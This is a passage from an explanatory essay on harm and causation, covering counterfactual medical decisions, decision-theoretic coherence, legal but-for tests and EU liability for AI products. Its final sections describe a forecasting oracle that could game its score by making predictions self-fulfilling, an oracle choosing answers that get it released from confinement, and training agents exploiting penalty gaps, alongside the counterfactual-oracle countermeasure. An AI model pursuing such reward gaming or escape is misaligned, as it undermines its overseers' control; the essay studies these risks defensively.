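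| Would live if nobody took the drug (trial) | 21 | 21 |

If all 100 men took the drug, 49 would live. All 49 are men who chose it, so the 30 who avoided it would all have died on it. But 21 of those 30 lived without it, so the drug would have killed them. If all 100 women took the drug, 49 would also live, but only 19 of them are women who chose it. The other 30 are the women who avoided it, who would all have lived with the drug. It kills no women and saves 28 of every 100.

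Mueller and Pearl conclude that counterfactual analysis reveals a danger to men that the trial could not show. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that this comparison is unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey. An interventionist can use the survey too, by treating a man's own choice as one of his recorded traits. Taking the drug lowers survival from 70% to zero among men who would avoid it, and raises survival from zero to 70% among men who would choose it. An interventionist who knows what each man wants would give the drug only to those who want it, and 70% of all men would live.

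Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. If the trial and the survey describe the same population, the data show that a treatment kills some people who would otherwise have lived if and only if they show that it lowers average survival among the choosers or among the avoiders. A treatment that lowers a group's average survival must kill someone in that group who would otherwise have lived. If the treatment lowers survival in neither group, the data fit a population in which everyone who would live untreated would also live treated, so they cannot establish that the treatment killed anyone.

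The theorem is about detecting harm, so the two sides can still disagree about what to do. Suppose a doctor has the survey but cannot find out what a particular man would have chosen, perhaps because he is unconscious. Dawid and Senn would give him the drug because it raises his chance of survival from 21% to 49%, but the doctor who gives triple weight to deaths caused by treatment would withhold it.

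Dawid and Senn also doubt that a trial and a survey would describe the same population in practice. They cite a study of osteoarthritis drugs that compared lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others. The protocols were nearly identical, but the patients at the two sets of centres differed at the start, and even the results for those taking lumiracoxib differed between the sets. Mueller and Pearl assume for simplicity that their sources have no such problems.

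Even with both sources, researchers can usually find only a range for the share of patients harmed. The example gives an exact figure because no avoider would have lived with the drug and no chooser without it. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that a harm-averse doctor often needs only an upper limit. The share saved always equals the share killed plus the average effect, here 28 points. If *H* is the share killed and deaths caused count triple, the doctor should treat when

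*H* + 0.28 > 3*H*

which means when *H* is below 14%. Dawid and Senn had given another set of survey figures to show that *H* can stay uncertain, in this case anywhere from 0 to 12%. But every value in that range is below 14%, so the doctor should treat. With a third set the upper limit is 16%, which leaves the decision open. It falls to 11.5% if we assume that the drug never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, and the doctor can then treat. Watson and Beckers set aside the ethical objections and answer only the complaint that the rule is seldom usable.

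### A cycle of three treatments

The examples so far have two options and two outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show what can go wrong with more. Their invented patient has latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not become active. They rank six possible outcomes from worst to best:

1. Death within a year
2. Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
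3. Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. Latent tuberculosis
5. Cure with side effects
6. Cure without side effects

Each option leads to one of two outcomes:

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1, for 1/6 of patients | 4, for 5/6 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2, for 1/2 | 5, for 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3, for 5/6 | 6, for 1/6 | 3.5 |

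If the utility of an outcome is its rank, the three options have the same expected utility and an interventionist is indifferent between them. Suppose a doctor changes treatment whenever at least as many patients would do better under the new one as would do worse. Trials don't show how the same patient would do under each treatment, so each comparison gives only a range for how many would do better or worse.

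Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics are better for the half of patients they would cure. The other half would get a resistant infection, and strong antibiotics are better for them only if they would have died untreated. At most 1/6 of all patients are in this last group, so between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better in total, and the doctor switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics.

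With weak antibiotics instead of strong, the half of patients who would have had the worst kind of resistance do better. The others do better only if weak antibiotics would cure them completely, which is again true of at most 1/6 of all patients. The range is the same as before, and the doctor switches again.

If the doctor gives no treatment instead of weak antibiotics, the 5/6 of patients whose infection would stay latent do better, except any whom weak antibiotics would have cured. Between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients are therefore better off, so the doctor stops treatment.

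The patient is back at the start after three changes, each of which seemed to help more people than it hurt. The first two comparisons are ties only in an extreme case, for instance if strong antibiotics would cure every patient who would otherwise have died.

Sawant and Stensrud attribute the cycle to a rule that counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Saving someone from death counts the same as sparing a cured patient some nausea. Giving extra weight to harms does not fix this. If a harm counts more than twice as much as a benefit, the doctor rejects both of the first two changes. If it counts more than a benefit but less than twice as much, the doctor cannot determine from the trials whether to accept either one.

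Expected utility avoids cycles because each option has a single score, but the order still depends on the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with an expected utility of 6, followed by weak antibiotics with 5 and no treatment with 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses.

The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues also gives each option a single score, as long as the default stays fixed. Suppose the default is no treatment, utility is the rank, and a patient's outcomes under different options are independent. The expected harm is then 0.83 for strong antibiotics, 0.69 for weak ones and 0 for no treatment. Since the options have equal expected utility, any harm-averse agent ranks no treatment first and strong antibiotics last.

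The doctor in the cycle compares each new treatment with the current one, so the default changes at every step. A harm-averse agent that did this while counting the size of each loss would instead reject every change, because the expected utilities are equal and only a change can cause harm. The patient would stay on whichever option came first. The example is therefore a strong objection to counting winners and losers in pairs, but a weaker one to penalising harm against a fixed default.

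### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, found trouble with only two options. A player faces a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and can switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. The results of the two guns are independent. Suppose that being saved by the switch is worth 0.5 and being killed by it costs 1:

| With the 1/6 gun | With the 1/7 gun | Probability | Value of switching |
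|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under the rule the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that this makes no sense, and it is hard to disagree, since nobody choosing between the two guns would care that the safer one might fire when the other would not have.

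They argue that the table records each gun's result as a fixed fact about the player, when it is a matter of chance. They propose first working out the player's chance of survival with each gun, then applying the unequal weights. Switching raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7, which is a gain for every player. Its value is therefore 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, and under the rule the player should now choose the safer gun.

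Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the gun example with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition. A new one fails in the 1/7 of people with a different, independent condition. The probabilities match those of the guns, but here particular people would survive with the old antidote and die with the new one. Gelman and Mikhaeil think someone might reasonably keep the old antidote to protect them, even though more people would die overall.

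The line between the two cases can be hard to draw. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could arrange to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. The number determines which customers are lost, as the genes determine the outcome in the earlier case, but the company can learn nothing else about a customer from it. They suggest treating this case like the guns case. Their test is therefore whether the differences between people matter for the decision, which cannot be determined from a statistical model.

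The same difficulty appears in how Watson and Beckers model chance. They allow an outcome to remain random even when all its causes are known, and they treat a patient's results with and without treatment as separate draws. Suppose a useless treatment leaves everyone with a 50% chance of recovery. By their definition it harms 25% of patients, because a quarter would recover without it but not with it. They note that a weight on harm chosen for patients with fixed responses is then stricter than intended, and suggest using the harm from an ineffective treatment as a guide when setting the weight.

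Koch and colleagues object that averaging over chance first does not give a unique answer. Let *y*₀ and *y*₁ be 1 if the player survives with the 1/6 gun and the 1/7 gun respectively, and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table can be written as

0.5 × (1 − *y*₀)*y*₁ − *y*₀(1 − *y*₁)

Putting the survival probabilities 5/6 and 6/7 into this formula gives −1/21 again, not 1/84. These two methods and many others agree whenever the outcomes are certain, so someone must choose among them. Koch and colleagues add that in the roulette game the proposal amounts to choosing the option with the higher chance of survival, which removes the special concern for harm.

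### Preferences over all potential outcomes

Gelman and Mikhaeil warned that a utility that depends on unrealised outcomes breaks the rules of classical decision theory, and that it should be possible to exploit anyone who follows it. The standard illustration is a money pump. If the tuberculosis patient would pay a small fee for each change of treatment, a dishonest seller could keep collecting fees by repeatedly switching the patient through the same cycle of treatments.

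The classical rules come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They concern preferences between lotteries, which give various prizes with known probabilities. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** someone who likes *p* at least as much as *q*, and *q* at least as much as *r*, likes *p* at least as much as *r*.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers *p* to *q* also prefers a 30% chance of *p* to a 30% chance of *q* when the remaining 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
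- **Continuity:** if *q* lies strictly between *p* and *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* is better than *q* and another is worse.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

The theorem allows prizes of any kind. Koch and colleagues let each prize consist of a decision together with the outcomes under every option. Taking a drug and surviving when you would have died without it is then a different prize from taking it and surviving when you would have lived anyway. Preferences over lotteries with these prizes satisfy the axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility. Harm-averse preferences are therefore coherent in the classical sense.

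This explains the tuberculosis cycle. The doctor prefers strong antibiotics to no treatment, and weak antibiotics to strong ones. But strong antibiotics are a different prize in each comparison. In the first, the prize is strong antibiotics for patients who would otherwise go untreated, and in the second, it is strong antibiotics for patients who would otherwise take weak ones. Because the two preferences have no prize in common, transitivity does not link them and they cannot form a cycle.

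The cycle appears when someone describes the options only by their results for the patient's health. Koch and colleagues call this a projection onto realised outcomes and distinguish two ways of doing it.

A menu-dependent projection compares each option only with the others then available. The tuberculosis doctor does this with two options at a time. Such choices can cycle, and an option chosen from a long menu can be rejected when some of the others are removed.

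A context-dependent projection fixes the full set of options in advance and scores each against all the others, even when some are not on offer. Suppose each tuberculosis option earns one point for every other option it beats, and a patient's outcomes under the three are independent. The first column of figures gives the average points when all three options are in the set, and the second leaves out weak antibiotics:

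| Option | Full set of three | Without weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1.11 | 0.42 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Weak antibiotics | 0.89 | – |

If the set is fixed to include all three options, each has one score, so there is no cycle, and giving no treatment ranks first. But whether it ranks above strong antibiotics depends on whether weak antibiotics are in the set. A doctor who had never heard of weak antibiotics would prescribe strong ones, but would prescribe nothing after learning about the weak ones, even though they rank last.

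Koch and colleagues recommend the context-dependent method for choosing the best of three treatments, and regard it as the natural reading of the tuberculosis case. They also restate a result from regret theory that supports the critics on one point. If the same utility function applies to every pair of options, and its choices must never cycle however the outcomes are correlated, then the utility must be the value of the person's own outcome plus a term that is the same whichever option the person picks. That term cancels when two options are compared, so only an actual-outcome objective remains. A utility function that penalises harm in these comparisons will therefore produce cycles for some sets of options.

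### Coherence and ethics

Coherence requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another, so someone who always prefers the option that kills more people is also coherent. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that harm aversion must be irrational, but it does not answer the mortality objection. The doctor who counts each death caused by treatment three times satisfies every axiom, yet 28 more men in every hundred still die. Koch and colleagues think statisticians should find the best decision for a given utility and leave the choice of utility to the ethical judgement and legal duties of the decision-makers.

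Koch and colleagues apply the numbers from the roulette example to bail decisions to show that the choice depends on the setting. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would avoid it under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants and causes the rearrest of 12% who would have avoided it if released. With the same weights as before, bail scores −1/21, so the judge releases everyone. Koch and colleagues find this reasonable because a judge may care more about avoiding the harms of state coercion than about preventing crime.

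The example is less decisive than it looks because, as they acknowledge, a standard utility that subtracts a penalty for every use of bail can also favour release. Here any penalty above 1/42 of the value of avoiding a rearrest would be enough. A reader may find release sensible because bail burdens everyone who has to pay it, regardless of what any defendant would have done otherwise.

The two reasons lead to different decisions if the rearrest rates stay the same but bail never causes a rearrest. Bail then prevents rearrest for 1/42 of defendants and scores 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84, so the harm-averse judge switches to bail. A judge who objects to the burden of bail still releases everyone, because the burden and the rearrest rates have not changed. Court records would look the same in this population as in the original, so an interventionist would make the same decision in both.

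## The but-for test in law

Dawid and Senn think a doctor should ignore what would otherwise have happened to the same patient. A court hearing an injury claim usually can't, because it has to decide whether the defendant should answer for one particular harm. Under the but-for test, the court asks whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. If it would have, the conduct was not a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the dominant explicit test in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort, the law of wrongs for which a victim can sue.

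Like a measure of harm, the test compares what happened with a baseline, but it gives only a yes or no answer. The claimant in a civil case must show that causation is more likely than not, while the prosecution in a criminal case must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

### What the court imagines away

Suppose someone wrongly destroys a life preserver on a tugboat, and a sailor falls overboard and drowns. According to the encyclopedia, the but-for test requires replacing the wrongful act with something else, not just removing it. The life preserver might have been hanging ready for use, or heavy seas might have destroyed it first. The court has to choose between these alternatives, just as anyone measuring harm has to choose a default action.

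This choice decided the result of *Perkins v. Texas & New Orleans R.R. Co.* (1962) in the Supreme Court of Louisiana. A mile-long freight train hit a car at a crossing and killed both people in it. The train was going 37 miles per hour, although the railroad's own limit in that town was 25. A warehouse blocked the view, so the crew saw the car only when the engine was 30 to 60 feet from the crossing. The widow of the passenger, Tanner Perkins, sued the railroad.

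The court agreed that the crew had been negligent but found that the speeding did not cause the death. The train needed 1,250 feet to stop at 37 miles per hour. If braking distance grows with the square of speed, the train would have needed about 570 feet at 25 miles per hour, so it would have run through the crossing anyway.

The widow argued that a slower train might have given the car time to get clear. A train that doesn't brake takes about half a second longer to cover 60 feet at 25 miles per hour than at 37. In that time, a car moves about 3 feet at 4 miles per hour and about 19 feet at 25. Witnesses estimated the car's speed at anywhere from 3 to 25 miles per hour, and the court dismissed her argument as conjecture.

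Other baselines would have given other answers:

| What replaces the actual train | Would Perkins have died? | Was the railroad's conduct a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| No train | No | Yes |
| A train doing 25 mph when the crew saw the car | Almost certainly | No |
| A train doing 25 mph for the whole of the last mile | Probably not | Yes |
| A train slow enough to stop in time | No | Yes |

If the counterfactual removed the train altogether, the railroad would count as a cause of every collision at the crossing, however carefully the crew drove. The court therefore removed only the wrongful part of the conduct, the extra 12 miles per hour.

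It also assumed the slower speed only from the moment the crew saw the car. If the train had kept to 25 mph for the last mile, it would have arrived about 47 seconds later, when the car had probably gone. But a train going even faster than 37 mph would also have missed the car, by arriving earlier. Speeding a mile away affects who is on the crossing when the train arrives, but it does not make a collision there more likely. The encyclopedia describes a similar case in which a speeding train reached a spot just as a tree fell there. Courts treat such results as coincidences and do not hold the defendant liable. The designers of side-effect penalties also had to choose whether to compare from the start or from the latest action.

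Two judges dissented. One, Justice Hamlin, thought even 25 miles per hour was too fast for such a dangerous crossing. With a lower speed as the baseline, the widow might have won, but she had conceded that 25 was safe.

### Two fires

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court illustrated this with an example from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American injury law published by the American Law Institute. Rosaria and Vincenzo are camping separately in a dry forest, and each carelessly leaves a campfire burning. The fires spread, merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed.

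Rosaria's fire and Vincenzo's fire would each have burned down the lodge alone, so neither is a cause under the but-for test. The truncated difference gives the same answer. If the lodge was worth $100,000 before the fires, it is worth nothing now and would be worth nothing without Rosaria's fire, so her harm is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0. Vincenzo's harm is also zero, although together they destroyed $100,000 of property. If only one of them had been careless, the owner could have recovered the full amount.

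One remedy is to ask whether each fire was a substantial factor in the loss. A Minnesota court did this in 1920 in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.*, where a fire allegedly started by a locomotive had merged with others. The railroad was liable if its fire was a "material and substantial factor" in the damage, according to LexPlug's summary of the case. Under this test, both campers caused the loss, since each fire was large enough to destroy the lodge.

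The encyclopedia calls the substantial-factor test circular and vague, and argues that it gives the right answer for the fires only because it leaves jurors free to follow their intuitions. The Massachusetts court found the test too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Jurors might excuse someone whose small mistake was necessary for the harm because the mistake does not seem substantial, or hold someone liable for a serious mistake without asking whether it made any difference.

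The court therefore abandoned the substantial-factor test in most negligence cases. Jurors now use the but-for test, and in the rare case with several sufficient causes, the judge uses the two campfires to explain that each fire counts as a cause. The court kept the old test for asbestos and other toxic substances, where it may be impossible to prove which exposure was necessary. Two of the five judges wanted to keep it for all cases with more than one cause. They feared that the change would hurt people with legitimate claims, and argued that juries already understood a substantial factor as one that made a difference. The judges in *Perkins* had also used the phrase that way, but under that reading neither camper would be liable.

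Richard Wright, a law professor, developed a more exact remedy called the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. Under this test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Wright (2001) compares the test with its rivals.

Rosaria's fire, the dry forest, the wind and the standing lodge form a set of conditions that was enough to destroy the lodge. Without her fire, the rest of the set would not have been enough, so her fire is a cause. Vincenzo's fire is also a cause, by the same reasoning applied to a set with his fire in place of hers. The but-for test gives a different answer because it doesn't leave out the other fire. If Rosaria's fire had burned the lodge down an hour before Vincenzo's arrived, only hers would be a cause, because his set would have lacked a standing lodge.

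Wright's test also works when no fire is sufficient alone. If there are three fires and any two would destroy the lodge, none of them is a cause under the but-for test. But each fire is a necessary part of a pair that is sufficient to destroy it, so all three are causes under Wright's test.

The answer can depend on how someone describes the conditions. Suppose the lodge needs 5 units of heat to burn, and fires of 5 and 2 units reach it together. A set of conditions that includes all of the larger fire doesn't need the smaller one. But a set containing the smaller fire and "at least 3 units of heat from the larger one" does, and both descriptions are true. According to the encyclopedia, courts in such cases always hold the person behind the large cause liable, but are inconsistent about the person behind the small one.

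The encyclopedia also argues that Wright's test is a different theory of causation rather than a repair of the but-for test, because it relies on general laws about which conditions are sufficient for which results. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, combines the two approaches by also requiring that the event make a counterfactual difference.

Another way to save the but-for test is to describe the harm in more detail. Without Rosaria's fire, the lodge might have burned a few minutes later or from a different side, so her fire was necessary for the destruction exactly as it happened. But almost anything affects the exact details of an event, so with enough detail, a hiker who moved a branch the day before also counts as a cause.

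Courts do not apply the reasoning about the fires to every case. Suppose a mechanic fails to repair a car's brakes, and the driver then fails to press them. Pressing the unrepaired brakes would not have prevented the harm, and neither would repairing brakes that the driver never pressed, so neither failure is a cause under the but-for test. According to the encyclopedia, courts mostly accept that result for failures to act, even when both people had a duty to prevent the harm.

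### Two cases in the US Supreme Court

Joshua Banka died in 2010 after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years for a dealer when death "results from" the use of the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received a 20-year sentence.

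In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that part of the conviction. It held that "results from" ordinarily requires but-for causation, and illustrated this with a baseball game. If a team wins 1–0, the victory results from its only home run. If it wins 5–2, it would be odd to say that the victory resulted from a home run in the first inning. The home run in the 1–0 game is a but-for cause even though good pitching was also necessary. Similarly, someone who poisons a sick man causes his death if the man would otherwise have survived his illnesses.

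The government had proposed counting a drug as a cause if it contributed to a mixture that was itself a but-for cause of death. It pointed out that at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. The Court replied that Congress could have written "contributes to" but had not. It did not decide how to treat a drug that would have been enough to kill by itself, because no expert had said this was true of the heroin. The ruling left Burrage guilty of selling the heroin.

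The issue in *Burrage* was whether anyone could prove what would have happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what the comparison should hold fixed. Employers had allegedly fired people for being gay or transgender, and federal law forbids firing someone because of sex. The Court applied the but-for test by changing one thing at a time. Suppose an employer fires a man because he is attracted to men. If the employer would have kept a woman attracted to men, the man's sex is a but-for cause of the firing. The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* explains that the employer can't escape liability by citing another factor that also contributed to the decision.

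This comparison holds the man's attraction to men fixed. If it held his being gay fixed instead, he would be compared with a woman attracted to women. An employer who objects to gay people would have fired her too, so his sex would make no difference. The Court answered that an employer who fires both people discriminates twice. Three justices dissented, and *Not the Standard You’re Looking For*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, disputes the majority's view that the but-for test is simple. Sexual orientation is defined partly by a person's own sex, so changing the person's sex in the comparison requires choosing whether to hold fixed their orientation or the sex they are attracted to.

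### Compensation for a lost chance

In *Doull*, a nurse practitioner failed to diagnose blood clots in Laura Doull's lungs, and Doull later died of a disease the clots had caused. An expert testified that the disease was already too advanced for an earlier diagnosis to change the outcome. The jury found negligence but no causation, so the family received nothing. Often no expert can tell what would have happened to an individual patient, and the court has only group averages.

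Suppose a clinic negligently misses the diagnosis of 200 patients, 100 with each of two invented diseases. We assume for now that prompt diagnosis never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, and that full compensation for a death is $900,000.

| Per 100 patients | Aggressive disease | Treatable disease |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with prompt diagnosis | 40 | 80 |
| Survive with missed diagnosis | 10 | 20 |
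| Die after missed diagnosis | 90 | 80 |
| Of these, would have lived with prompt diagnosis | 30 | 60 |
| Probability that the clinic caused a given death | 33% | 75% |
| Compensation for deaths the clinic caused | $27 million | $54 million |
| Compensation under the ordinary rule | $0 | $72 million |

Under the ordinary rule, a family recovers full damages if the clinic more likely than not caused the death, and nothing otherwise. The families of patients with the aggressive disease therefore all lose, although the clinic caused 30 of the deaths. The families of the 80 patients with the treatable disease all win, including the 20 whose relatives would have died anyway.

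The families who lose would still lose without the assumption about prompt diagnosis. By Kallus's range, the clinic could have caused between 30 and 40 of the 90 deaths from the aggressive disease. Even if it caused 40, the probability that it caused any given one of those deaths would be only 44%.

Some courts treat the lost chance of survival as an injury in itself and award part of the full amount. If each of the 90 families receives a third, or $300,000, the total is $27 million, which matches the harm. If a court instead bases the award on the fall in the survival rate from 40% to 10%, each family receives 30%, or $270,000, and the total is $24.3 million. The $2.7 million difference corresponds to the ten survivors, who lost the same chance but have no death to claim for.

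This replaces a question about one patient with a difference between two survival rates, which a trial can estimate. The drawback is that 60 of the 90 families receive money for deaths the clinic did not cause, while the other 30 receive only a third of their loss. The encyclopedia describes this as a switch from a counterfactual theory of causation to a probabilistic one.

According to the encyclopedia, criminal courts in effect make the same switch when but-for causation is impossible to prove. The Supreme Court refused to do so in *Burrage*, although one expert had said that Banka would have been much less likely to die without the heroin. The Court asked whether making a death 50% more likely should be enough for a conviction, or 15%, or 5%, and found no answer compatible with proof beyond reasonable doubt. It is easier to justify reducing compensation in proportion to a probability than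 to treat guilt as a matter of degree.

### Why causing harm is not enough

An event has many but-for causes. According to the encyclopedia, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. A negligence claim therefore requires more than a but-for cause. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it. The harm must also fall within the foreseeable risks that made the conduct careless, which lawyers call legal or proximate cause. For example, a railroad that carelessly delays a train is not liable if a flood hits the train much further down the line, even though the train would have escaped the flood had it been on time.

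Once a court finds the defendant liable, it makes a second comparison to set the damages. It usually aims to put the claimant in the financial position they would have been in without the wrong. Suppose an injury reduces a carpenter's income from $60,000 a year to $40,000, with ten years left until retirement. The lost income is $200,000. If the carpenter already had an unrelated illness that would have forced them to stop working after three years, the loss is only $60,000.

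The baseline is this carpenter's own future, not an average person's. The same principle can increase the damages. Someone who carelessly knocks over a person with unusually brittle bones must pay for the fractures, even if most people would only have been bruised.

The second comparison could undo the special rule for the two campers. Without Rosaria's fire, the lodge would still have been worthless, so under a strict comparison she would owe $0. To award the owner any damages, the court has to leave Vincenzo's fire out of this comparison as well.

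### Proof when an AI system is opaque

Someone injured by an AI system may be unable to find out why it acted as it did. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses this for defective products, which now include software. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones.

Suppose an insulin pump controlled by a learned model gives a patient a dangerous overdose. The patient must still prove that the pump was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The court therefore compares the pump with one that lacks the defect, as the court in *Perkins* compared the train with one travelling at a proper speed. A pump is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or people are entitled to expect, not merely because a better pump exists.

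The directive makes this easier to prove. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the pump was defective. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. An overdose would meet this condition if the defect were a fault in the dosing software.

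A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, perhaps because nobody can interpret the model. The patient then need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that the patient entered the wrong weight. The presumptions determine which side loses when nobody can find out what a sound pump would have done.

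The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss from a wrong answer. A Chinese court considered a claim about a wrong answer in January 2026. A chatbot had invented a university campus in reply to a user's question and promised compensation if it was wrong. The news site Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. The court dismissed the claim and, by Thorpe's account, found no negligence, harm or causation. Because there was no harm to explain, the ruling gives little guidance for cases in which someone is injured by acting on a chatbot's advice.

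Some cases of that kind are now before American courts. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* describes a complaint from October 2026 over the death of Bowen Wan, who had cut her daily dose of the drug from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. A court applying the but-for test would have to choose between imagining no chatbot and imagining one that told her to see a doctor.

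A court can also dismiss a case before considering but-for causation. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn. Those arguments concern foreseeability and duty, not whether the shooting would have happened anyway.

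### Judging before and after the event

The judges in *Perkins* knew how fast the train was going, how far away the car was and who died. In structural causal model terms, a court infers the noise from what happened and then changes the defendant's conduct. An agent choosing an action doesn't know how things will turn out, so it has to average over the possibilities. The legal rule for a single case is therefore a poor guide to the penalty an agent should face when it chooses an action.

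Suppose the clinic in the example could spend $10 million to diagnose all 100 patients with the aggressive disease promptly, which would prevent $27 million of harm. A clinic that cared only about money would not do this under the ordinary rule, because it expects to pay nothing for missed diagnoses. Proportional compensation of $27 million would give it the right incentive. According to the encyclopedia, economists who see liability as a way to influence future behaviour often define a cause as something that raises the probability of harm. A designer who wants to influence an agent's choices therefore has reason to penalise the increase in risk instead of copying the 50% threshold.

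As in the case of the two fires, two agents that are each penalized only for harm that would not have happened without them could burn down the lodge together and receive no penalty. Judges made an exception when such a case came before them, but an agent in training might find the gap before its designer does. A phrase like "substantial factor" would also be hard to turn into code. Wright's test is easier to compute, but only with a model of which conditions are sufficient for the harm.

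The requirement of a breach is harder to copy. A careful doctor whose patient dies from a correctly chosen treatment is not liable, but a harm-averse agent that compares treatment with no treatment is penalized for the death. Comparing with careful conduct, as the court did in *Perkins*, would remove that penalty. Careful conduct is close to the safe policy that Lindner and colleagues recommend as a baseline for side effects, but someone has to specify it in advance. In *Perkins*, the railroad's rules already set a speed limit, which the widow accepted as safe. An agent doing an unfamiliar task may have no accepted standard of care.

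## Question-answering systems scored as if nobody read the answer

AI researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. An oracle has a simpler baseline than a standard of care. If it can affect the world only through its answers, it has no influence when nobody reads them, and the designer can create that situation some of the time by hiding an answer.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

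Suppose an oracle forecasts a share's price a week from now and loses points equal to the square of its error. If nobody hears the forecast, the price has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $20. The best forecast is then $100, and the expected loss is 20² = 400 points.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that if people hear the forecast and trust the oracle enough, a forecast that the share will be worth nothing may quickly bankrupt the company. The forecast is then exactly right and loses no points, so an oracle scored on what actually happens does better by bankrupting the company than by forecasting $100.

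More generally, let μ(*o*) and σ²(*o*) be the mean and variance of the outcome once people have read the answer *o*. The expected loss is

(*o* − μ(*o*))² + σ²(*o*)

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so a forecaster can only reduce the first term, by moving *o* closer to the mean. When people react to the answer, both terms depend on it. The oracle can then score better by giving an answer that makes itself true or makes the outcome easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if the forecast doesn't come true.

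A forecast might also lead people to do things they would never otherwise have considered. According to *Predicting perverse donors*, whether a pure predictor would cause this depends on how strongly such unusual forecasts confirm themselves and how well the system can search for them.

### Rewarding only the hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a pessimistic assumption. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the incentive to escape, but it would also remove any incentive to be accurate. Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

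1. Someone asks for the value of *F*, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives an answer *o*.
3. With some small probability, an erasure event occurs. The answer has no effect on whether it does.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until it can measure *F*, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward.

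The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the erasure event *E* occurs and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of *F*. Minus the squared error is one example. With that rule, the expected reward is

E[*R*] = P(*E*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*] = −P(*E*) × [(*o* − E[*F* | *E*])² + Var(*F* | *E*)]

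This has the same two terms as before, but the answer can now affect only the first. Nobody reads the answer during an erasure, so the mean and variance of *F* are the same whatever the oracle writes. The best answer is therefore *o* = E[*F* | *E*], the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that would cause a bankruptcy by forecasting it, or persuade someone to release the oracle, gains no reward from doing so, because it can have these effects only when the reward is already fixed at 0.

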